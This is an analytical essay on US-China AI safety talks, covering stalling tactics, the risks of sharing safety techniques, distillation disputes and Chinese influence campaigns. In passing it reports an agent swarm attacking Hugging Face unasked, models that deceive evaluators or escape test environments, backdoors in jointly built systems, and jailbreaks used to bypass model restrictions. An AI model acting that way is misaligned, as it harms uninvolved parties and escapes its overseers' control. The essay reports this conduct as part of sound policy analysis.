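Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiators and later became president, gave the fullest account of this tactic. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), he said that Iran had been pursuing fuel technology since the late 1980s. According to the extracts in *Rouhani in his own words*, from the United States Institute of Peace, he said Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. He said Iran was still installing equipment at Isfahan while it talked to the Europeans in Tehran, and that the "calm environment" allowed it to finish. He added that even talks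 without results would delay the Security Council's involvement.

On this account, Iran met both conditions for gaining time, because it solved a technical problem and the board held off. The board waited until 4 February 2006 to ask the agency's head to send its resolutions and reports on Iran to the Security Council, according to ElBaradei's (2006) covering letter.

Other Iranians described the same suspension as a goodwill gesture. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, an Iranian diplomat, told Arms Control Today that Iran had delayed resuming enrichment work to prove its good intentions. He said the Europeans had promised that if Iran extended the suspension to research and to Isfahan, the matter would come off the board's agenda and inspections would become routine. MERIP's *Iran's Nuclear File* (2005) argues that the demands on Iran went well beyond its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation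 Treaty. If that is right, Iran could have wanted a settlement while resenting the terms it was offered.

Rouhani's remarks are mixed evidence of Iran's sincerity. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, he said that Iran's leaders had already decided on the steps they promised the Europeans. They would have announced unilaterally that Iran would sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but they made a deal to get commitments in return. Iran therefore gave up little by making these concessions, so they are poor evidence that it was sincere. But if its leaders had already decided to take these steps, they weren't planning to break their word when they promised to take them.

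Rouhani was speaking to Iran's Supreme Cultural Revolution Council. The speech was published in a Persian journal in September 2005, with no place or date given for its delivery. If he gave it while the talks were still going on, he may have been trying to persuade sceptics to let them continue. If he gave it afterwards, he was defending his record. Either way, he had a reason to make the talks sound like a clever manoeuvre, but less reason to invent the work at Isfahan.

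The Europeans also gained some time, since Iran did suspend part of its enrichment work. They were not always in a hurry either. They were due to present a detailed proposal by the end of July 2005, and Iran reportedly allowed them several more weeks (MEMRI, *Senior Iranian Official*, 2005). The talks may also have gained Iran less time than Rouhani claimed. If the board had referred Iran to the Security Council in 2003, a divided council might have done nothing, and Iran would have finished the Isfahan plant anyway.

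This is good evidence that Iran used the talks to gain time, but much weaker evidence that it did not want an agreement. If Rouhani described the bargain correctly, the Europeans' more obvious mistake was to accept a suspension that covered what Iran had already mastered but not what it still needed to learn.

### Stalling from a position of strength

A stronger party can use talks to stall, just as a weaker one can while it catches up. *Words of War* describes at length how France, much the stronger party, did this to the Roman Republic in 1849. Revolutionaries had driven out the pope and founded the republic. Louis Napoleon, the French president, sent between seven and eight thousand soldiers to restore the pope. The Romans beat them back on 30 April, inflicting about 850 casualties, two weeks before French legislative elections.

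On 8 May, Louis Napoleon ordered the diplomat Ferdinand Lesseps to Rome to arrange a ceasefire. The same day, he secretly promised reinforcements to his general, Oudinot. Lesseps agreed a two-week truce with the Romans and, at Oudinot's request, got permission for French troops to occupy several hills overlooking the city, supposedly for the soldiers' health. By 31 May, Lesseps had signed a treaty of alliance. Oudinot refused to sign it and handed him an order to return to France. The siege began on 3 June with French troops already on the high ground, and the republic had fallen by the start of July.

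Lesseps did not know that the French government did not want the agreement he was negotiating. Because he was sincere, the Romans could not have discovered the government's intentions by judging his character, however carefully they did so.

The talks made France's victory easier. The reinforcements were coming regardless, and Min concedes that France would have won anyway. The Romans, who hoped for French protection against Austria, had little choice but to negotiate. But Min points out that France got the hills without fighting for them, and that Garibaldi's Roman troops returned to the city, where they were easier to defeat. The talks also quietened opposition to the war in France around the elections.

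This case also raises a problem for Min's statistics, because his discussion treats France as the target of the war even though its army had landed in Italy and marched on Rome. There may be a defensible coding rule behind this, but "the side that was attacked" is evidently not always the side a reader would expect. That is a reason to be careful about concluding from his averages that talks mainly help victims.

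The United States has used arms talks to stall its own allies. In the 1970s, several NATO members wanted to cut their armed forces, and Washington feared having to pay more for Western Europe's defence. According to *Words of War*, the United States proposed negotiating reductions with the Soviet bloc so that the allies would delay their own cuts. The Soviet Union also encouraged the talks, and both governments intended them to languish, so they misled people who hoped for an agreement more than they misled each other. The allies largely kept up their military spending.

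American negotiators who had dealt with communist governments in Korea and Vietnam wrote books, including *How Communists Negotiate*, complaining that the other side wasted time. Min is unconvinced by the implied contrast with other governments, because in his evidence governments of every kind use talks to promote their own interests.

In the chip dispute of November 2026, the United States may be the side benefiting from delay, because its rule applies while China holds back the countermeasures it has threatened. This does not mean that Washington planned the delay, but a Chinese official worried about talks being used to gain time could cite this dispute instead of going back to 1849.

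### A six-month pause and a four-month lead

Suppose a rival reaches each level of AI capability four months after the leader does. The leader agrees to pause for six months while the two governments negotiate. If the rival keeps up its usual pace, it catches up after four months and ends the pause two months ahead.

More generally, let *G* be the leader's initial lead in months, *T* the length of the talks, and *a* and *b* the pace of the leader and the follower during that time, where 1 is normal and 0 is a complete stop. The lead at the end is *G* + *T*(*a* − *b*). With a lead of four months and talks lasting six, this gives:

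| What happens during the talks | Calculation | Leader's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 4 + 6(1 − 1) | 4 months |
| Both pause | 4 + 6(0 − 0) | 4 months |
| Leader pauses, follower keeps its pace | 4 + 6(0 − 1) | −2 months |
| Leader pauses, follower runs at half pace | 4 + 6(0 − 0.5) | 1 month |
| Leader runs at half pace, follower keeps its pace | 4 + 6(0.5 − 1) | 1 month |

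If neither side pauses, the talks do not reduce the leader's lead, however long they go on and however insincere the follower is. The danger arises when the leader pauses and the follower does not. The result is the same whether the follower secretly breaks a promise to pause or never makes one.

How fast the follower can move during a pause depends partly on where its progress comes from. Kimmel notes that American critics accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A follower that relied entirely on copying would not slow down immediately, because it would still have four months of the leader's work to catch up on, provided it could get access to that work. It would stop once it drew level, since there would be nothing new to copy, so the leader would lose its whole lead but would not fall behind. Most companies presumably do some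 copying and some research of their own, and would end up between level with the leader and two months ahead.

The initial lead matters just as much, and nobody knows it precisely. The estimates of China's lag mentioned earlier ranged from almost nothing to twelve months. Across that range, a six-month pause would leave the leader anywhere from about six months behind to six months ahead if the follower keeps its normal pace. Comparing open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones would not establish the lead between the two countries, because American companies also publish open models and a Chinese company may keep a better one to itself.

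The effect of a pause also depends on what it covers. A leader that delayed releasing new models but kept training them would lose much less than the table shows. A follower could agree to stop large training runs just after finishing one, then spend the next six months on improvements the agreement did not mention. This would repeat the problem with the Iranian suspension. The table also leaves out any safety benefit, and a government might reasonably give up part of its lead if the pause made a serious accident less likely.

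Neither government has announced an agreement that would require its companies to pause, so for now either side could gain time mainly in trade. China would benefit if Washington put off further chip controls until after the Miami summit, and the United States would benefit if Beijing put off its countermeasures. These delays may do harm, but they would be much easier to recover from than six months of lost research, because a government that decides it has waited too long can still issue the rule it was holding back.

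## Gaining information and technology through cooperation

A government cannot take back a technique its scientists have explained to a rival, so giving away knowledge is a more lasting risk of safety cooperation than delaying a trade restriction.

Sharing safety methods can help a rival because many methods that make an AI model safer also make it more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, gives several examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. This can discourage harmful answers, but it can also teach the model a ruling party's ideology if that is what the raters prefer. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as training material for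 a model meant to help with them. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, largely to find out whether it is safe enough for its purpose, but a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips.

RAND considers the United States clearly ahead in technical safety, so Washington has more techniques to lose than Beijing. But Beijing has other information to protect, since a Chinese company that took part in joint tests would show the Americans what its best models can and cannot do.

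### Four risks and four kinds of safety work

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of what different kinds of safety work might give away. It describes four risks. First, joint research may advance the most capable models everywhere, which would bother a state that wants to keep the new abilities to itself. Second, cooperation may help a rival more than oneself, which mainly worries whoever is ahead. Third, it may expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers would need to know a country's power grid well to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it. Finally, a hostile partner may use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in a jointly built system.

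Planting a backdoor would clearly be exploitation, but an advance that helps the rival more may only be an unequal bargain.

The authors rate each risk for four areas of technical safety:

| Area of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
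| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a company used to train it. They rate well because checking a claim usually reveals less than an open-ended investigation. For example, investigating what data went into a model may reveal a great deal, while confirming that a given model was trained on a given dataset reveals little beyond the answer. The parties can also agree beforehand on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

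Cooperation on verification still carries some risk. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips also sees the security systems. A rival that helps design a verification mechanism could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance, so a government planning to sign an agreement and cheat would have a particular reason to volunteer for this work. One proposal is to develop such mechanisms in the open and pay outsiders to find the flaws. That would probably work better for software than for chips, which are harder for outsiders to examine.

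Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a threshold above which a model poses an unacceptable risk. The paper gives them its lowest rating, "minimal", for every risk because they mostly set down what both sides already know. A detailed standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, could reveal weaknesses in existing defences, so the paper proposes sharing only its general outline. The paper also acknowledges that states and companies use standard-setting to favour their own industries. It accuses Chinese actors of having done so with telecommunications standards, but considers this the exception. The "minimal" rating therefore means that a protocol gives away few secrets, but a country could still lose commercially from one.

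Infrastructure includes shared computing clusters and software for running safety experiments. A partner could use a shared cluster to train a dangerous model, although it would have trouble hiding a large project on machines that both sides operate.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are riskier to share than they look. A good tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model, so a government that shares its best testing methods may also be sharing ways to improve a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also contain specialist knowledge about those subjects, and joint testing may require one side to let the other use an unreleased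 model.

This bears directly on the agenda the two governments set in September 2026. The incident channel needs a shared definition of an incident, which counts as a protocol. Bessent wants exchanges on testing models before release, which count as evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against evaluations, and they point out that a test for false or biased content reveals little. But a model's ability to find flaws in software revived American interest in talks, and tests for that ability are among the more sensitive ones.

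The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The paper does not determine how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so it cannot show whether a riskier project might be worth more than a safer one.

### Where RAND draws the line

RAND proposes the simpler rule of being wary of technical subjects and talking about non-technical ones. These include frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" that mark when a model's abilities deserve greater concern, incident reporting, and the experience of running a safety institute. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a scheme should work.

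Both publications thus favour protocols. They differ on verification, which is technical work that RAND's rule would discourage if taken literally. The advantage of RAND's rule is that a diplomat can follow it without an engineer's help, whereas the approach of Bucknall and colleagues requires someone to judge, for each project, what the other side already knows. But technical and non-technical topics are harder to separate than they seem. Two governments that agree on a red line for cyberattacks will soon have to discuss how to tell when a model has crossed it, which means discussing technical evaluations.

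RAND is cautious about sharing these techniques, even though it accepts that China's skilled researchers will discover most of them on their own. It argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress in the leading laboratories speeds up. How much a leak shortens that lead depends on what was holding the rival back. Suppose a rival is four months behind and learns a technique it would otherwise have found three months later. Its lag may fall to one month if it lacked only that technique, but it will stay almost four months behind if it was waiting for chips, however good the technique is. The harm from sharing therefore depends partly on export controls on chips, and an American government that believes its controls work has less reason to fear technical exchanges.

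A cautious negotiator could also start with what both countries have already published. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024 and compared them in their original languages. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on telling users how a system works. The agreement is more credible because they left out international declarations to focus on what each country told its own people.

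The American evidence for this overlap relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has revoked, so the overlap may now be smaller. Discussing positions that both sides have already published reveals nothing new to a rival, but each delegation could have learned much of the same by reading.

### Sharing the locks but not the weapons

In the best-known case of a government deliberately making a rival's weapons safer, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. PALs are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University examined how countries share such technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), and Bucknall et al. and RAND both use the case to think about AI.

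Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why the United States was able to explain the locks while keeping its sensitive weapons information to itself. Both countries clearly gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons they secured. A useful test for AI is whether a safety measure can be described without describing how to build the model. A procedure for reporting accidents easily passes this test, but RLHF fails because it is part of how developers build a useful model.

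Better protection for model weights is an intermediate case. Stronger defences at a Chinese laboratory would make the weights harder for criminals to steal, which would benefit the United States too, but they would also make the laboratory harder for American spies to enter. The PAL raised no such difficulty because the United States did not plan to use Soviet warheads.

RAND emphasises relationships more than simplicity. It says that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the sharing succeed, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. On this view, talks that achieve little now may still be useful, because the participants will know each other if a serious danger appears. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who wants a dialogue to continue can make it after any disappointing meeting, and three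 countries are not many to generalise from.

American policymakers also feared that if Pakistan's government had better control over its warheads, it would feel able to keep them closer to readiness, so the locks would raise the overall danger. RAND applies this reasoning to AI. Chinese commanders might put a more reliable model into systems where they would not have trusted the old one. If the model was safer but still not safe enough, an accident would become more likely. A better model would also make China a stronger military competitor. All of this could happen without theft or misuse. Chinese planners could have the same worry about American forces.

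### What a rival can copy without talks

This caution would be pointless if the rival could get the same knowledge anyway. Americans who think it can may point to distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the developer does not need the teacher's source code or internal parameters.

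The American complaints became more official in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In April, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaking American models to bypass their restrictions (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

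In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber defence agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American systems since 2024 (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). The agencies said the companies had done so "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing had directed them.

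China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day, calling its claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in Chinese state media. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had itself accused American developers of training their models on the outputs of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

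The ministry's statement is partly a denial and partly a defence. If distillation is normal, a company may have done a great deal of it without doing anything wrong. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the American agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. The two governments therefore disagree mostly about access and scale. Moonshot's denial is more specific, attributing the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's architecture.

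Independent evidence supports part of the American account. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found that distillation of American models had become common in Chinese industry, with government encouragement (Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). This finding does not establish that the six companies used fraudulent accounts. The best evidence of that would be the American companies' own records, but those companies compete with the ones they accuse. In September, Anthropic put the number of suspicious exchanges at nearly 200 million. A longer period and better detection could explain some of the increase since February.

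Safety talks can still give away information that a rival could not get through distillation. Chinese engineers who can question an American model all day will learn more about its abilities than any diplomat would tell them, so talks give away little in that respect. But distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to Reuters. The model's answers also reveal little about how the developer tests its models, which dangerous behaviour it has seen in private or what its next model can do. Experts at a joint workshop might disclose all three.

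American companies may also be able to stop some of the copying. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report that Z.AI had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that such safeguards mainly affect the later stage of training, in which developers refine a model for specific tasks. Limits on compute do more to hold back the first and most expensive stage. The report on Z.AI relies on unnamed sources, and software projects run late for many reasons. But if the report is right, the claim that China will get everything anyway is weakening, and a testing technique that leaks through safety talks would be worth more to a Chinese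 company than it would have been a year earlier.

Published research supports the objection better. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety since 2017. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author, but anyone can read them once they are published. A negotiator loses nothing by discussing a method that is already public. The objection fails for companies' unpublished work and for government secrets about weapons and infrastructure.

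### What each government learns about the other

The American government also has much to learn from talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that dialogue with Chinese officials was national "self-preservation". She said it gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI and into its successes and failures. Chow quotes her asking whether the United States would want to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

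Chu's first point need not worry a sincere Chinese counterpart, because governments hold safety talks partly so that each can see what the other is doing and is less likely to panic over it, and both can gain from that. But if the United States invited Chinese experts to describe their models' vulnerabilities and then used the answers to attack those models, it would be exploiting the cooperation in the same way that Americans fear China would. Chu is a former official and was not announcing a policy, but Chinese officials can still read her remarks.

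Each side can also learn from a complaint. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American trade officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended the technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments (Khaleej Times). The Americans learned what Beijing might be willing to act against. If they described particular cases, the Chinese learned something about which methods American companies could detect. That information would be useful both to a rival that only wanted to copy more discreetly and to a regulator who meant to stop the theft.

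Each government can protect its secrets by sending people who know little or by telling its experts to say little, but this makes the talks less useful. If China did send too few engineers to Geneva, as the Americans complained, such caution may be the reason.

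## Influencing the other side's domestic debate

A government can also get better terms from a rival, without making a better offer, by changing what people in the rival's country will accept. The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with a foreign counterpart and also with the legislators, companies and voters at home who can reject the result.

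Suppose that China offers safety promises in exchange for advanced chips. Beijing would require at least 60,000 chips a year, and the US Congress would tolerate sales of up to 100,000 (both numbers are invented), so the negotiators can settle anywhere in between. If a campaign then persuades American voters that chip sales protect jobs, and Congress raises its limit to 150,000, Beijing can hold out for more than 100,000. The American negotiators can no longer refuse by truthfully saying that Congress would reject such a figure.

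A successful campaign may even make an agreement unnecessary. If Americans decided on their own to build fewer data centres, China would get much of what it could hope for from a limit on American compute and give up nothing in return. China would then be better off without an agreement than it was before, so the United States would have to offer more to get it to sign one. A government hoping for this outcome would have a reason to feign seriousness in safety talks, since people are more willing to slow down if they think their rival is cautious too.

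America's domestic debate is easier to influence than China's. Anyone can join it on social media, the parties compete for votes, and a local council can delay a data centre. China censors its internet and has no opposition party to take up a foreigner's argument. But Chinese officials and scientists can be persuaded. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the latest version of China's AI safety framework mentions models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. American researchers worry about the same things. The Chinese experts may have reached these conclusions on their own, but if American arguments helped, that kind of persuasion is the purpose of a safety dialogue. Influence becomes exploitation if a government uses the talks to urge restraint on the other country's public while planning none itself.

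### American calls to slow down, as seen from Beijing

Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, thinks Beijing may see an opportunity in the current American debate. He told WVIA that Chinese officials can see Americans growing sceptical of data centres and the heads of the best American companies warning that their own systems may be unsafe. Officials who take safety seriously would apply those warnings to Chinese companies too, which he puts only a few months behind. Officials thinking about competition might prefer to let the Americans struggle with the problem while Chinese companies sell their models around the world and say little about safety.

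Center describes an incentive but gives no evidence that Beijing has acted on it. China could do so simply by carrying on as before. He also advises American negotiators to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI". A Chinese official who heard the whole interview could conclude that the Americans, too, put competition first.

The most prominent call to slow down came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

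Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

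In the essay, Amodei also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against chip smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres, theft of models and unauthorised distillation. He thought a wider American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later. In the meantime, the two countries could start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

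Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains what China would be leading in, or how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination. A country also needs factories, energy and trained people to build drones. He adds that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so encourage the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

To a Chinese official, Amodei's plan could look like a proposal that the United States get further ahead before negotiating. Some American policymakers suspect China of having the same plan for itself. Amodei runs a private company, and President Trump played down calls for a slowdown the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But the November chip rule restricted remote access, as Amodei had wanted. This makes it harder for people in Beijing to consider his fear of runaway agents separately from the export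 controls, though it doesn't show that he influenced the rule or that his fear is insincere.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. A senior Chinese security official had published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

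Zhao points out that Guo was responding to Amodei's framing of the issue and took no position on any particular way of pacing AI, so his response was not a refusal to slow down. Guo did not say whether Chinese companies would admit outside evaluators or accept a speed limit if American companies did the same. Checking safety during training is only guidance under China's safety framework, and no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese laboratory while it trains a model. Beijing has publicly rejected Amodei's account of China but has not said what it would do if the Americans slowed down.

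### Would China gain from an American slowdown?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes for granted that China would gain from an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China might gain much less than people assume, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones. They can distill American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and pick up ideas from published work or espionage. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these benefits.

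Chinese companies would therefore slow down when the leader did, like the copying follower in the earlier calculation of a pause. If American companies kept developing models but held each one back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. The real gap might then stay the same or widen, although the best publicly available models would look closer together. Limits on American compute, or on the use of AI to automate research, would reduce the United States' lead, but according to the article they probably would not eliminate it.

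The estimate is only as reliable as the figure for how much Chinese companies gain by following, which nobody can observe directly. But China's leaders may be no better informed. If they overestimate how much an American slowdown would help them, they will be too eager to encourage one. If American politicians make the same mistake, they will be too quick to suspect that China is behind it.

The American debate has since moved towards legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an essay in which Amodei proposes principles for an AI law, including outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. A rival that wanted to influence the outcome could now try to sway Congress as well as public opinion.

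### Fake Americans and electricity bills

There is good evidence that people in China have covertly tried to influence American debate about AI infrastructure. In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, which it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

The operators in the first group wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for short English comments, posing as Americans from various backgrounds. The comments blamed data centres for higher household electricity bills. Some of the material came from a real regional newspaper's reporting on capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high. Fake accounts then posted the comments on X, next to links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, which would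 make them only loosely connected to the officials who negotiate with Washington.

The second group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technological dominance, and told ChatGPT to leave Xi Jinping out of the pictures. The group's prompts suggested a connection to China's police and public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, employed the operators.

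Hardly anyone seems to have noticed either campaign. OpenAI rated the second as Category One on the Breakout Scale, the rating for influence operations that stay on one platform and show no sign of reaching a wider audience. Most of its posts attracted little or no visible response. OpenAI also found no meaningful spread of the data-centre campaign beyond the operators' own activity. OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

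In August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that about 200 of them were posting about AI and energy policy in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* mentions thousands of followers but notes that X gave no figures for engagement or reach. The followers may also be fake. According to Radio Big Boy (2026), the research firm Graphika separately linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-affiliated operation. That number doesn't measure how many people read their posts.

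Both companies have an interest in the subject, because OpenAI needs data centres and so do the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk. It would suit OpenAI to blame public opposition on China, so its finding that the campaigns failed is more believable than a claim of success would have been. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, an outside researcher who tracks foreign influence campaigns, reached a similar view. He told NPR in June, before X's announcement, "We haven't found much" (WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*). He thought Chinese state media were more interested in promoting China's own data centres. He could not rule out secret payments to American influencers, but saw no need for them when so many real people were already angry.

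A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. Posts that almost nobody answered are unlikely to have caused such a large rise. Other polls have put opposition anywhere from 32 to 71 per cent, probably in part because they asked different questions. A small foreign effect would be impossible to detect in results that vary so much.

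The campaigns are better evidence of what the operators wanted. OpenAI compares them to a 2022 Chinese-linked operation against companies planning to process rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, outside China. Fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over a plant it planned in Texas, then attacked a Canadian and an American company. Some of the operators posed as Texans, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant concluded that the operators aimed to damage companies challenging China's dominance of the industry. So the data-centre campaigns fit an earlier pattern in which Chinese-linked operators tried to turn local people against a rival industry.

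The posts that OpenAI and X describe were about power bills, the grid, tariffs and the profits of data-centre owners, and had little to do with AI safety. Neither company reports a Chinese campaign for slower AI development on safety grounds, or one that used the official talks. The operations are a reason to expect that someone in China would try such a campaign if it looked promising, but they are not evidence that Beijing is feigning its interest in safety talks.

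### Blaming China to win an argument at home

American politicians and companies have used suspicion of China for their own purposes. On 31 August, Trump defended data centres by writing that China "could not be happier" with the movement against them, according to The Western Journal's *X Caught a 200K-Account Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Panic* (2026). In early June, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups were accusing China-linked actors of stirring up opposition. Investors have also invoked China to oppose safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites an essay against AI safety regulation by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which called Chinese domination the greatest risk of AI.

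The accusations have often gone well beyond the evidence. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a giant data centre in Utah, claimed that two of its opponents, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates and a non-profit called Alliance for a Better Utah, were Chinese "cells". Both denied it. O'Leary alleged that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR checked the non-profit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years.

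O'Leary had relied on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry. House Republicans also cited the report when they asked the government for a briefing. The report said that Chinese state media were openly campaigning against American data centres. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* objects that the report's evidence consisted of stories about protests and energy costs, subjects that news organisations in many countries had also covered.

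Supporters of AI safeguards exaggerate too. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded a group that promotes them, told Deseret News (2026) that there were "not just 200" accounts but "probably 200,000". X had estimated that the whole bot farm had 200,000 accounts, but it counted only 200 that posted about AI and energy.

Such accusations affect negotiations even when they are false. If voters come to believe that any restraint on AI is a Chinese plan, American negotiators will find it harder to win support at home for an agreement, however sincere Beijing may be. The same can happen in China, where an official who favours stricter rules for AI laboratories has a harder case to make once state media have described pacing as containment.

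### Who benefits, who started it and whether it is true

An argument can benefit a rival without being false or planted by that rival. The benefit does give the rival a motive to plant it, which is a good reason to look for payments, instructions or fake accounts. Even if investigators find them, the argument could still be right.

The claim about electricity bills is an example. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that data centres are raising electricity prices in her area, and then learns that Chinese accounts are spreading the claim. If the operators would have spread it just as readily whether or not it was true, she should still think 40 per cent. If they prefer claims they can support with links to a local newspaper, as the operators OpenAI caught apparently did, the fact that they spread this one might be very slight evidence that it is true. She would learn much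 more from auction results and utility bills.

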